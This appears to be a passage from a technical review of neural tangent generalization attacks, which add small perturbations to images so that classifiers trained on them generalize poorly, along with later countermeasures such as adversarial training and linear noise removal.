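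Limited numerical precision also makes the calculation harder. In the matrices that Ameli and colleagues studied, the largest eigenvalue was more than 10¹² times the smallest, and rounding to 32-bit numbers could turn small positive eigenvalues negative. The formula for full training divides by these eigenvalues, so small errors in them can cause large errors in the result. Stopping at a finite t is safer, because the factor (1 − e^(−ηλt))/λ never exceeds ηt for any positive λ.

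Yuan and Wu reduce the computation by splitting the training set into blocks and solving each block separately. With 40,000 images in ten blocks of 4,000, solving the equations takes a hundredth of the time it would take for the whole set at once. But the surrogate for each block models a network trained on that block alone, so perturbations to images in different blocks aren't optimized jointly. In their tests, larger blocks gave stronger attacks, but going from blocks of 1,000 to 4,000 multiplied the running time by about ten.

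*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time and storage needed for the empirical kernel by a factor of up to about 100,000. The method first replaces the training set with a small synthetic one, which cuts the number of gradients by a factor of 20 to 100. It then projects each gradient onto a few random directions and merges the projected gradients into a still smaller set. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, five merged gradients were enough to reach 76% accuracy and match the original ResNet-18 on 78% of predictions.

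*Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) estimates the kernel by moving the weights along a random combination of the training gradients and measuring how the outputs change. Each estimate takes about one extra forward and backward pass. The method is meant to balance the terms of a loss function in physics problems.

Neither method, as it stands, solves the designer's problem. Mahowald and colleagues' method compresses away the individual training images, but a designer has to differentiate with respect to those images. A random estimate built from fewer than n draws gives a matrix that can't be inverted, so the designer would need many draws or some regularization. Both methods might still help screen candidate perturbations, but neither work tests this.

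### Other ways around the inner problem

The alternative that takes the least computation is to fix the network's weights in advance. Yuan and Wu describe one such method, the Return Favor Attack, which Chan-Hon-Tong published in 2019. It first finds weights that perform badly on held-out data, then perturbs the training images so that these weights fit them well. Because the weights are fixed, each image can be perturbed separately and easily, and the whole computation took Yuan and Wu about 10 minutes. But a network trained on the perturbed images starts from different weights and may never get close to the bad ones.

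Alternating methods update the network and the noise in turn. In DeepConfuse (Feng et al., 2019), one network generates the noise while another trains on the noisy images. This accounts for how training responds to P, but the two networks work against each other and may not converge. Yuan and Wu report that perturbing CIFAR-10 takes 5 to 7 days with DeepConfuse and about 5 hours with their kernel method, using blocks of 4,000 images. They classify both alternatives as white-box because neither explicitly provides for a target with unknown weights, though one can still test whether the noise transfers.

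Back-gradient methods differentiate through a shortened training run without storing it. Muñoz-González and colleagues start from the final weights and run gradient descent backwards, adding back each step that training subtracted. Their runs lasted 60 to 200 steps in most experiments. The reversal is only approximate, because it uses the gradient at the later weights in place of the earlier ones. In a direction where training shrinks the error by 10% per step, 200 reversed steps recover only about 13% of the starting error. (Engstrom and colleagues count plain gradient descent as irreversible and add that reversal causes problems with numerical precision even where it is possible in principle.)

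The attack raised a small network's error at spotting spam to as much as 25%, with 100 training emails and control of 15% of the data. Ten poisoned digits among 1,000 training images had no significant effect on a convolutional network with over 450,000 parameters, although the same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. These attacks also used wrong labels, so they had more freedom than a clean-label perturbation.

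Engstrom and colleagues compute exact gradients through complete training runs. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the weights at a few points and reruns training from the nearest saved point whenever it needs an intermediate state. If it divides the run into k segments at each level, T training steps require about k logₖ T saved states and 1 + logₖ T training runs. For 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is roughly 40 saved states and five runs. The method also requires every random choice in training to be repeatable.

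Gradients through training can explode even when they are computed exactly, so they also change the training routine until its outcome varies smoothly with the data. Wider layers help, as does normalizing values before the activation function instead of after it. They also divide the network's output by 10. By the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, a smaller output should make training less lazy, that is, move it away from the kernel regime. Useful gradients through training therefore do not seem to require that regime.

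They then let an attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, choosing any valid pixel values and labels. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. They also inserted the poisoned images into the training set of a standard routine, because an attacker can't make a victim use the smoothed one. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the effect transferred.

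| Method | How it models the response of training to P | Cost | Knowledge of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | Ignores it | Minutes | Architecture and final weights |
| Alternating updates | Follows it, but may not converge | Days | Architecture and final weights |
| Back-gradient | Approximates it over a short run | Several times a short training run, per update | Training procedure, or a substitute |
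| Exact gradients | Exactly, for a smoothed routine | Several full training runs, per update | A similar training procedure |
| Infinite-width NTK | Exactly, for a network that learns no features | Hours, using blocks | No weights; a rough match in architecture helps |

Only the exact method includes both parts of the slope described in the previous section, because real training lets the perturbed data change the network's features. But its gradient is specific to one training routine and one random start, while the kernel formula averages over all random starts of a very wide network. No direct comparison shows whether including both parts of the slope or averaging over random starts matters more for transfer, and the two groups' attacks use very different perturbation budgets.

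## How do neural tangent generalization attacks make images hard to learn from?

Yuan and Wu differentiate the kernel formula to compute a neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA). They want to let data owners publish images that people can view and use normally, but that are of little value to anyone training a network without permission.

### The objective and the algorithm

The designer sets aside some clean images as a held-out set and perturbs the rest to maximize the held-out loss L(F(P), y_val) from the previous section, changing no pixel by more than ε. The designer has to choose the training time t in the formula for F(P) in advance.

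The search uses projected gradient ascent:

1. Start from any perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the held-out loss with respect to every training pixel.
3. Move each pixel value up or down by a fixed step, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and return to step 2.

On CIFAR-10, Yuan and Wu build the perturbation in ten steps of 0.003 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and limit the change in each pixel to 8/255, or about 0.031. If the perturbation starts at zero, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout changes by 0.03, which is almost the limit.

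Yuan and Wu save time and memory by running the search separately on blocks of 4,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for MNIST. With ten equal blocks, the calculation uses a tenth of the entries in the kernel matrix.

### How correctly labelled images can teach the wrong rule

This objective can do damage without changing any labels, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose that images of two classes differ only in how blue they are. Relative to the average, the blueness is +0.02 in class +1 and −0.02 in class −1, and the budget is 0.03. The designer lowers the blueness by 0.03 in every training image of class +1 and raises it by 0.03 in every training image of class −1. The training images now have values of −0.01 in class +1 and +0.01 in class −1.

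A linear model f(x) = θx fits these labels perfectly with θ = −100. For a clean image of class +1, it predicts −100 × 0.02 = −2, which has the wrong sign, and its accuracy across all clean images is zero.

Photographs have many features, and a designer limited to small perturbations can't reverse all of them. But the example explains how accuracy can fall below chance, as it did in one of Yuan and Wu's experiments on MNIST. They computed the perturbation with a fully connected kernel for t = 512 and trained a fully connected network on the perturbed images. Its test accuracy fell from 96.3% to 1.2%, while guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the network must have learned something systematically wrong about clean digits.

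### The experiments

Yuan and Wu tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 2,600 ImageNet training photographs of bulbuls (a family of songbirds) and jellyfish, with perturbation budgets of 0.3, 8/255 and 0.1 respectively. They perturbed every training image because they assumed that the owner releases the whole dataset.

"Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks" uses two kernels. One describes a five-layer fully connected network, and the other describes a network with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The convolutional kernel has no pooling because pooling would have taken too much computation.

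The perturbed images were then used to train five kinds of finite network. Two have essentially the same layers as the kernels, with widths of up to 512 units or 64 channels. Another is a fully connected network with ReLU units. The last two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, differ greatly from the kernels. They are much deeper and are trained with cross-entropy, a changing learning rate, and randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images.

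The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The baselines are the Return Favor Attack, which fits the noise to a fixed set of bad weights, and DeepConfuse, which alternates between training a noise generator and a classifier. Both baselines use a convolutional surrogate. The two NTGA columns use a convolutional kernel with t = 8 and a fully connected kernel with t = 4,096.

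| Target network | Clean data | Return Favor | DeepConfuse | NTGA, convolutional kernel | NTGA, fully connected kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 49.6% | 41.3% | 32.6% | 28.8% | 20.6% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 54.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% | 32.1% | 26.0% |
| Convolutional | 78.1% | 73.8% | 44.8% | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| ResNet18 | 91.9% | 89.5% | 41.1% | 33.3% | 39.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 92.7% | 90.5% | 55.0% | 37.8% | 47.4% |

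The results for ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are the most impressive, because the designer used no knowledge of their architecture. According to Yuan and Wu's code page, DenseNet121 reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the perturbed training images but about 37% on test images. A user who looked only at training accuracy would notice nothing wrong. The test accuracy is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the network does learn something useful.

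Yuan and Wu chose the best t for each kernel after seeing the results, which an owner could not do. This matters little for the comparison with the two baselines, since the convolutional kernel with t = 1 also beats both on all five networks.

The attack usually works better when the kernel more closely matches the target network, but the plain convolutional network loses more accuracy when the attack uses the fully connected kernel than when it uses the convolutional kernel built from the network's own layers. Yuan and Wu suggest that, without pooling, infinitely wide convolutional networks behave much like fully connected ones. This would explain why the two kernels give similar results, but not why the fully connected kernel reduces accuracy more.

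The effect on the ImageNet photographs is smaller, even with a budget three times as large as on CIFAR-10. ResNet18's accuracy falls from 99.8% to 76.4%, and DenseNet121's from 98.4% to 72.8%. Guessing between two classes gives 50%, so ResNet18 loses about 47% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 72% on CIFAR-10. The two image sets differ in resolution, size and number of classes, and the experiments don't show which difference is responsible.

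### When the attack takes effect

The best choice of t depends on the target. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for perturbations computed at different times:

| t | ResNet18, convolutional kernel | DenseNet121, convolutional kernel | Fully connected network, fully connected kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7% | 43.5% | 36.1% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| 64 | 34.9% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| 512 | 44.8% | 50.2% | 26.0% |
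| 4,096 | 52.5% | 59.6% | 20.6% |
| Infinite | 81.5% | 83.2% | 43.6% |

A perturbation designed for a fully trained network is by far the weakest in every column. The kernel formula suggests why. To compute the weights of the training examples, it multiplies each eigenvector component of the labels by (1 − e^(−ηλt))/λ, where λ is the component's eigenvalue. For components with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, the factors are about 1 and 10 at ηt = 10, but 1 and 1,000 after infinite training. The prediction after infinite training can therefore be very sensitive to patterns that the network learns last, and the gradient directs the noise towards them. This noise hardly affects a target network that stops training before it learns those patterns.

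Yuan and Wu give early stopping as the reason. When they simulated training on CIFAR-10 with the fully connected kernel, the infinite-time perturbation did the most damage only after about a million steps, long after a developer would stop. The simulated stopping points agreed well with those of the real fully connected network, so a designer can use such simulations to choose t.

Another possible reason for ResNet18 is that its features change during training, so a fixed kernel probably describes the later stages less well than the early ones. If so, a perturbation designed for infinite training time would fail even if ResNet18 trained for very long.

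An experiment in the supplement shows that timing matters even without feature learning. Yuan and Wu used infinitely wide networks as the targets too, and varied their depth, initial weights and training time. These targets have fixed kernels, so they don't learn features. Perturbations computed for short times still worked better against targets that trained briefly, and those computed for long times worked better against targets that trained for longer. It remains unknown how much of ResNet18's resistance comes from timing and how much from feature learning.

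The choice of t also changes how the noise looks. For small t it consists of broad, smooth patches, and for large t it becomes fine-grained. On the ImageNet photographs, the only difference that Yuan and Wu could see between clean and perturbed images was a change of hue. They connect this with earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency patterns first. (Those findings concern how the network's output varies from one input to another, whereas the coarseness of the noise concerns how brightness varies across one image. The two are probably related because photographs differ from one another mainly in coarse properties such as overall colour, so a network can pick these up early.)

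### Why the images have to be perturbed together

Yuan and Wu call their noise "collaborative", because many slight changes, designed together, add up to a large effect. They tested how much this matters by varying the block size, using the fully connected kernel on CIFAR-10:

| Images per block | Convolutional network | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8% | 89.8% | 91.1% | 5.8 seconds |
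| 100 | 69.0% | 80.3% | 83.8% | 16.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 49.6% | 58.4% | 3.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 36.1% | 39.7% | 47.4% | 34 minutes |

With one image per block, the noise is almost harmless, even though every row uses the same noise budget. Accuracy was still falling at 4,000 images per block, so larger blocks might lower it further.

Yuan and Wu attribute the method's success mainly to collaboration, but the block size also determines how realistic the surrogate is. A network trained on a single image of a cat would classify every image as a cat to some degree, and nine out of ten held-out images in CIFAR-10 belong to other classes. The easiest way to raise the network's loss is to make the training image more similar to held-out images in general. The same holds for an image of a dog or a ship, so the noise would contain little information about the class. A surrogate trained on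 a block of 4,000 images is much closer to a real classifier.

Yuan and Wu don't report a test that separates the effect of the surrogate's realism from that of designing the noise jointly. Such a test could compute each image's noise with the full block in the kernel but keep all the other images clean. If this noise were nearly as harmful as the jointly designed noise, the surrogate's realism would matter more than joint design.

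The 34 minutes listed in the table for blocks of 4,000 is probably the time for one block. Ten blocks would then take 5.7 hours, which is close to the five hours mentioned earlier for CIFAR-10. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a separate measurement of 5.2 hours, which fits this reading. Different machines can work on the blocks in parallel.

### When only part of the data is perturbed

A developer who collects images from many sources will have clean images as well as perturbed ones. Yuan and Wu tested this case by training a fully connected network and DenseNet121 on versions of CIFAR-10 with different shares of perturbed images. NTGA lowered accuracy more than the baselines did at every share, but accuracy did not fall much when a fair number of the images were clean.

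The example with the blue images is similar. If the designer perturbs a fraction p of them, θ has the same sign as 0.02(1 − p) − 0.01p. As long as p is below two thirds, this is positive and the model classifies every clean image correctly.

In real networks, perturbed images may not interfere with learning from clean ones. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, using noise of their own design. A ResNet-18 trained on only the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.6% accuracy, and adding the other 60% in perturbed form made almost no difference. They explain that the average loss gradient on the perturbed images is nearly perpendicular to the average on the clean images, so a small training step on the perturbed images barely changes the average loss on the clean ones.

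An owner whose images make up a small part of a large dataset therefore can't expect to spoil the resulting model. At best, the owner can hope that the perturbed images add nothing to it. Yuan and Wu argue that this may be enough, because it gives developers a reason to discard the images.

### Why the noise works on other networks

Yuan and Wu give three reasons why noise computed on the kernel transfers to networks such as ResNet18. The mean prediction is an average over infinitely many randomly initialized networks, so the noise does not depend on the weights of any one network. Infinitely wide networks can approximate any function, so they should "cover" target networks of any architecture. Finally, the held-out loss of a wide network should be a smoother function of the training pixels, which makes it easier for gradient ascent to find noise that also works on other networks.

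Averaging over random starts gives good reason to expect the noise to transfer between networks with the same architecture, but it doesn't explain transfer to a residual network, which the average doesn't include. Yuan and Wu also didn't compare noise computed from the infinite-width average with noise computed from one finite network's kernel, which would have shown how much the averaging contributes.

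The argument from universal approximation is weak. Universal approximation means that some setting of a wide network's weights approximates any given function, but the attack uses only one function, the mean prediction after training on a particular dataset. A ResNet trained on the same data can learn a different function and respond differently when the data change.

To measure smoothness, Yuan and Wu computed the Hessian of the loss with respect to the training pixels, rather than the weights, for fully connected networks of width 32 to 1,024 and convolutional networks with 16 to 512 channels. In wider networks, the 100 largest eigenvalues were more evenly distributed. They interpret this as a sign of a smoother loss surface and expect infinite width to give the best transfer.

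This evidence has several gaps. Eigenvalues can be more evenly distributed without curvature being lower. For example, eigenvalues of 60 and 60 are more even than 100 and 1, but their sum is larger. The measurement is also local and covers 100 directions, while a single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Most importantly, Yuan and Wu did not compute noise on surrogates of each width and measure how well it transferred, so the Hessians show that curvature changes with width but not whether that change is related to transfer.

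Yuan and Wu give a better argument for smoothness in the supplement, where they replaced the ten small steps with a single step as large as the budget. If the gradient hardly changes within the budget, one step should work nearly as well as ten. It did on CIFAR-10, where, with the convolutional kernel at t = 8, ResNet18 reached 32.5% accuracy when trained on one-step perturbations and 33.3% on ten-step ones. On MNIST, where the budget is almost ten times as large, the result depended on t. At t = 512, the convolutional network kept 81.1% accuracy with one step but only 19.3% with ten. The surrogate's loss therefore seems smooth enough for small budgets and short training times, but that does not by itself explain transfer to other networks.

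The smoothness argument resembles one that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made about several kinds of attack. They also derived a more direct condition for transfer. Let g be the gradient of the target's held-out loss with respect to the training pixels, and let ĝ be the surrogate's version of it. A small perturbation of length ε in the direction of ĝ raises the target's loss by about

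ε · |g| · cos(angle between g and ĝ).

Under this formula, a smooth surrogate is useless if its gradient points the wrong way. In their experiments with altered training data, alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients mattered more than a stable loss surface, and the best surrogates were usually about as strongly regularized as the target. Among support vector machines, surrogates with less stable losses transferred better. The experiments used only 500 training digits and simple surrogates such as logistic regression, so the results may not carry over to NTGA. But they are a reason to measure the alignment between the kernel's gradient and a real network's, which Yuan and Wu did not do.

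A rival explanation is that NTGA's noise gives a network a "shortcut", an easy way to fit its training labels that clean images lack. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the noise that NTGA adds to CIFAR-10, without the images, and labelled each piece with the class of its image. A linear model fitted these labels with 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the clean images. They then generated random noise that a linear model could also fit easily, without using a surrogate, and it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.5%. If most networks learn simple patterns first, noise of this kind should transfer whether or not the surrogate resembles the target.

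A 2026 study by Liu and colleagues provides direct evidence that a real network uses the shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 on NTGA images, then added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. In 88% of cases, the network gave the label that belonged to the noise, regardless of what the image showed. The model of the blue images would do the same, because its noise of ±0.03 outweighs the real difference of ±0.02.

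The kernel could still play a useful role if the shortcut explanation is right. NTGA's objective doesn't require simple noise, so following the kernel's gradient must have produced it. But Hapuarachchi and Xiong note that a method called autoregressive perturbation also makes data hard to learn from, using noise that a linear model can't separate by class. And because simple noise works without any surrogate, NTGA's success against ResNet18 is only weak evidence that the kernel predicts how a ResNet responds to changes in its training data.

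## Does the protection survive later tests?

NTGA has mostly done poorly in later tests. Several other kinds of noise lower a network's accuracy more, and a developer can undo most of the effect of NTGA's noise if they expect it. In 2026 Hapuarachchi and Xiong published the fullest re-examination so far, testing NTGA alongside seven rival methods.

### The rivals

The rival methods produce their noise in very different ways:

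- *Error-minimizing* noise lowers the training loss on each image, leaving little error for training to correct.
- *Error-maximizing* noise raises the loss of a network already trained on clean images. The altered images are adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them.
- *Robust error-minimizing* noise keeps the training loss low even if the developer alters the images during training.
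- *One-pixel* noise changes the same pixel in every image of a class, with no limit on the size of the change.
- *Autoregressive* noise follows a fixed rule that computes each value from neighbouring ones, so it needs no optimization.
- *Synthetic* noise is the random but easily classified noise of Yu and colleagues, who proposed the shortcut explanation.

The remaining rival is DeepConfuse, one of Yuan and Wu's two baselines. Several groups have trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with these kinds of noise and measured accuracy on clean test images, where lower accuracy means stronger protection. Hapuarachchi and Xiong used a ResNet50. Yu and colleagues used a ResNet-18, as did *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) and *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023).

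| Noise | Hapuarachchi and Xiong | Yu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 55.3% | 33.3% | 16.3% | 40.8% |
| Error-minimizing | 30.8% | 19.9% | 13.2% | 24.6% |
| Error-maximizing | 76.6% | 6.3% | 22.5% | 8.0% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 52.9% | – | 13.1–27.1% | 26.9% |
| One-pixel | 32.2% | – | – | 15.4% |
| Autoregressive | 58.0% | – | – | 13.8% |
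| Synthetic | 47.3% | 13.5% | – | 25.8% |
| DeepConfuse | 40.2% | 28.8% | – | – |

Error-minimizing noise beats NTGA in every column. Synthetic noise beats NTGA wherever both appear, and takes under three seconds to generate, compared with about five hours for NTGA. NTGA was the weakest of the eleven kinds of noise that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested.

The figures depend heavily on how the developer trains. Error-maximizing noise is the strongest in two columns and the weakest in Hapuarachchi and Xiong's. They started from a pretrained network and trained it for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, without flipping or cropping the images. A network that already has useful features and changes slowly may rely less on the noise, which would explain why every figure in their column is the highest in its row. They give no accuracy for clean images in this set-up, so the size of each drop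 is unknown. (Yu and colleagues' figure for NTGA matches Yuan and Wu's own to the second decimal, so it may not be a separate measurement.)

NTGA did better in one later test than the original experiments suggested. When Fu and colleagues applied it to 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 8/255, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 8.4%. Yuan and Wu's much weaker result on bulbuls and jellyfish therefore does not mean that NTGA generally fails on ImageNet photographs.

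Yuan and Wu published NTGA in July 2021, not in 2018 as Hapuarachchi and Xiong write. Error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise appeared the same year, so NTGA did not come long before them. NTGA also beat its baselines in the gray-box setting (known architecture, unknown weights) in the results Yuan and Wu reported for their convolutional network, although Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that it did not.

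### Adversarial training

The best-studied countermeasure is adversarial training, originally devised to make models resist adversarial examples. At each step, the developer searches within a chosen radius of each training image for the change that most increases the loss, then trains on the altered image. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a VGG19, another standard image network, this way with a radius of 4/255. It reached 83.4% accuracy when trained on NTGA images, compared with around 85% when trained on clean ones.

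Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explain why this works. Suppose the owner changed no pixel by more than ε, and the developer searches within a radius of ε. The original clean image then lies inside the region that the developer searches around the perturbed one. The worst loss in that region is at least as large as the loss on the clean image, so

average loss on clean images ≤ average worst-case loss on perturbed images.

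The left-hand side can't exceed the right-hand side for any model and any noise within the budget. Adversarial training reduces the right-hand side, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that training can make it small.

Tao and colleagues also analyse a simple two-class model to show what the developer gains and loses from adversarial training. Each image has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many faint features, which average +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. An owner who can shift each feature by 0.02 can reverse the signs of all the faint averages. With 40,000 faint features, the best classifier for the clean data is 98.7% accurate, but the best classifier for the perturbed data classifies only 9.0% of clean images correctly. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 gives the faint features no weight, because their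 averages are smaller than the radius. The strong feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy.

Fu and colleagues measured the same trade-off in real networks. They trained ResNet-18 on NTGA images with different radii, where a radius of zero means ordinary training:

| Radius | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, NTGA | ImageNet (100 classes), clean | ImageNet (100 classes), NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 16.3% | 80.7% | 8.4% |
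| 1/255 | 93.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 85.1% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 89.4% | 69.7% | 66.0% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 89.0% | 66.6% | 63.1% |

A radius well below the noise budget of 8/255 is enough to recover most of the accuracy. But the best accuracy from training on NTGA images is still 5 percentage points below that of ordinary training on clean images for CIFAR-10, and 14 points below for ImageNet. The owner keeps some protection because adversarial training lowers the developer's accuracy even on clean data.

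Adversarial training also makes NTGA images useful in a mixed dataset. Fu and colleagues reached 91.7% accuracy by adversarially training with a radius of 2/255 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 80% of the images carried NTGA noise. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 83.4%, so a developer who knows this has no reason to discard the protected images.

### Finding the shortcut with a linear model

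Yu and colleagues based the shortcut explanation on linear models fitted to the noise alone, which they isolated by subtracting the clean images. A developer doesn't have those images. Hapuarachchi and Xiong instead fitted a linear classifier to the perturbed images themselves. It fitted 99.8% of the NTGA training images, compared with 48.0% of the clean ones. (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had already included such a test in an appendix, though Hapuarachchi and Xiong believed theirs was the first.) A developer can therefore detect NTGA noise by checking whether a linear model fits a set of photographs suspiciously well.

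Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found a way to remove noise of this kind:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, it has ten lists of 3,072 weights, one list per class.
2. Treat these lists as ten directions in the space of images, and subtract each image's component along them.
3. Train the network on what remains.

Filtering the NTGA images with a linear model raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 40.8% to 82.2%. This takes far less computation than adversarial training, because the developer fits the linear model and filters the images only once.

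In the next table, the linear fits come from Hapuarachchi and Xiong. The other columns come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who used a radius of 8/255 for adversarial training.

| Training images | Linear model's fit | No countermeasure | Linear removal | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | 100% | 15.4% | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| Synthetic | 100% | 25.8% | 88.0% | 86.2% |
| Error-minimizing | 100% | 24.6% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
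| NTGA | 99.8% | 40.8% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 77.8% | 26.9% | 25.8% | 87.1% |
| Error-maximizing | 76.1% | 8.0% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| Autoregressive | 48.8% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| Clean | 48.0% | 94.4% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

Linear removal works well when the linear model fits nearly all the images, and hardly at all when it doesn't. Noise can be harmful without being linearly separable, and autoregressive noise is the clearest example. A linear model fits images with this noise no better than clean ones, yet training on them lowers ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8%. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate autoregressive noise, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that the noise need only be simple. The shortcut explanation still holds if it is broadened to include simple noise that isn't linearly separable.

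Networks trained on NTGA images can learn useful features as well as the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on these images, kept all the layers except the last, and refitted the last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 57.1%, compared with 36.0% when the other layers had random weights. The features kept improving throughout training even though the network's own test accuracy stayed low. Low test accuracy is therefore not reliable evidence that an owner has kept the content of the images out of a model.

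*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) traces the protection's effect to the network's early layers. Networks at first learn from both the content and the noise, but the early layers soon respond mainly to the noise and pass this bias on to the later ones. The paper proposes a staged training method that avoids this and reports that it defeats all the leading protection methods of the time.

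### Did the kernel or the shortcut make NTGA work?

The kernel's objective can itself produce a shortcut, as a short calculation shows. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and stop training so early that the outputs have hardly moved from zero. The weights in the kernel formula are then close to ηt yᵢ, so the prediction is

f(x) ≈ ηt Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Suppose also that the kernel is simply the inner product x · x′. The gradient of the held-out squared loss with respect to training image xᵢ is then approximately

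−ηt · yᵢ · s,

where s is the sum of the held-out images in class +1 minus the sum of those in class −1. Since s is the same for every training image, the gradient depends on the image only through its label. NTGA moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so every image in class +1 receives the same noise and every image in class −1 receives its exact opposite. A linear model can separate this noise perfectly, and removing one direction from the images removes all of it.

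NTGA uses a nonlinear kernel and longer training times than those in this calculation, so its noise varies from image to image. But removing ten of 3,072 directions restores most of ResNet-18's accuracy, which suggests much of the harm comes from a shared pattern like the one calculated here.

For standard image networks, the kernel seems to be one way of finding a shortcut, and not an especially good one. Perturbations can transfer between architectures without a kernel. Synthetic noise, which uses no surrogate, limited four networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families to between 10.6% and 28.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

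The case for the kernel explanation is stronger in fully connected networks. Yuan and Wu's simulations predicted when such a network would stop training, and hence which t would do the most damage. Neither can be predicted just from the existence of a shortcut. Yu and colleagues tested their synthetic noise on convolutional networks, so their results don't show whether it would match NTGA on fully connected ones. It would also help to measure how well a linear model fits NTGA's noise at each t. If better fits went with more damage to ResNet18, the shortcut would explain the effect of t as well.

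Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest that kernels may help attacks transfer. As further evidence, they cite a 2022 attack by Tsilivis and Kempe that uses the NTK to alter test images, and they describe it as the only other NTK-based attack. They overlook Hayase and Oh's backdoor attack from the same year. That attack is a harder test of the kernel, because a backdoor has to produce a label the attacker chose, not just lower accuracy.

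### Cleaning the images or avoiding the labels

Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite work showing that two ordinary kinds of image processing, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, also weaken NTGA. The greyscale result is unsurprising, since hue was the only difference Yuan and Wu could see in their perturbed ImageNet photographs. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) enlarges the training set with altered copies of the images, such as blurred or recoloured ones. It uses nonlinear changes because linear methods of removing noise work poorly on some types, such as autoregressive noise. NTGA no longer protected the data in these tests.

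A more elaborate method, AVATAR, uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn random noise into pictures step by step. The developer adds enough random noise to an image to drown out the owner's perturbation, then runs the diffusion model to restore a clean-looking image. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that AVATAR defeats NTGA, error-minimizing noise and error-maximizing noise. They also cite a later method that cleans the images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Its creators claim better results than AVATAR's.

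Self-supervised learning avoids the problem differently. SimCLR, a well-known example, trains a network without labels to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of the same image. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a 2024 study by Wang, Zhu and Gao in which NTGA failed to reduce SimCLR's performance, probably because NTGA's noise is useful mainly for predicting labels, which SimCLR's main training stage doesn't use.

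### Noise built to resist countermeasures

Fu and colleagues designed robust error-minimizing noise to withstand adversarial training. They train their surrogate adversarially and choose noise that keeps its loss low even after the worst change to the data within a given radius. Under adversarial training with a radius of 4/255, this noise held ResNet-18's accuracy to 48.2%, compared with 89.0% for NTGA.

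The noise budget has to exceed the radius of the adversarial training it is meant to withstand. Otherwise the developer's search region includes the clean image, and the worst-case loss is at least the loss on that image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a radius of 8/255, equal to the noise budget, and recovered 87.1% accuracy. The protection also weakens when some of the data are clean. With 80% of the images protected and a radius of 4/255, Fu and colleagues measured 88.1% accuracy, compared with 79.4% from training on the clean images alone.

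*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) describes another way for noise to survive adversarial training. If a linear model can still separate the classes after every image has moved anywhere within the radius, an adversarially trained network behaves much like a linear model and does poorly on clean images. This too requires a noise budget larger than the radius. With a smaller budget, the clean images would lie inside the separated regions, so a linear model could classify them perfectly. Linear models can't do that for ordinary photographs.

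One-pixel noise avoids the limit by changing a single pixel by much more than any usual radius. It held VGG19 to 12.2% accuracy under adversarial training in Hapuarachchi and Xiong's test, but linear removal defeats it. Of the eleven datasets Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested, only the one combining one-pixel and error-minimizing noise withstood both countermeasures. Models trained on it reached 12.2% accuracy with adversarial training and 39.4% with linear removal.

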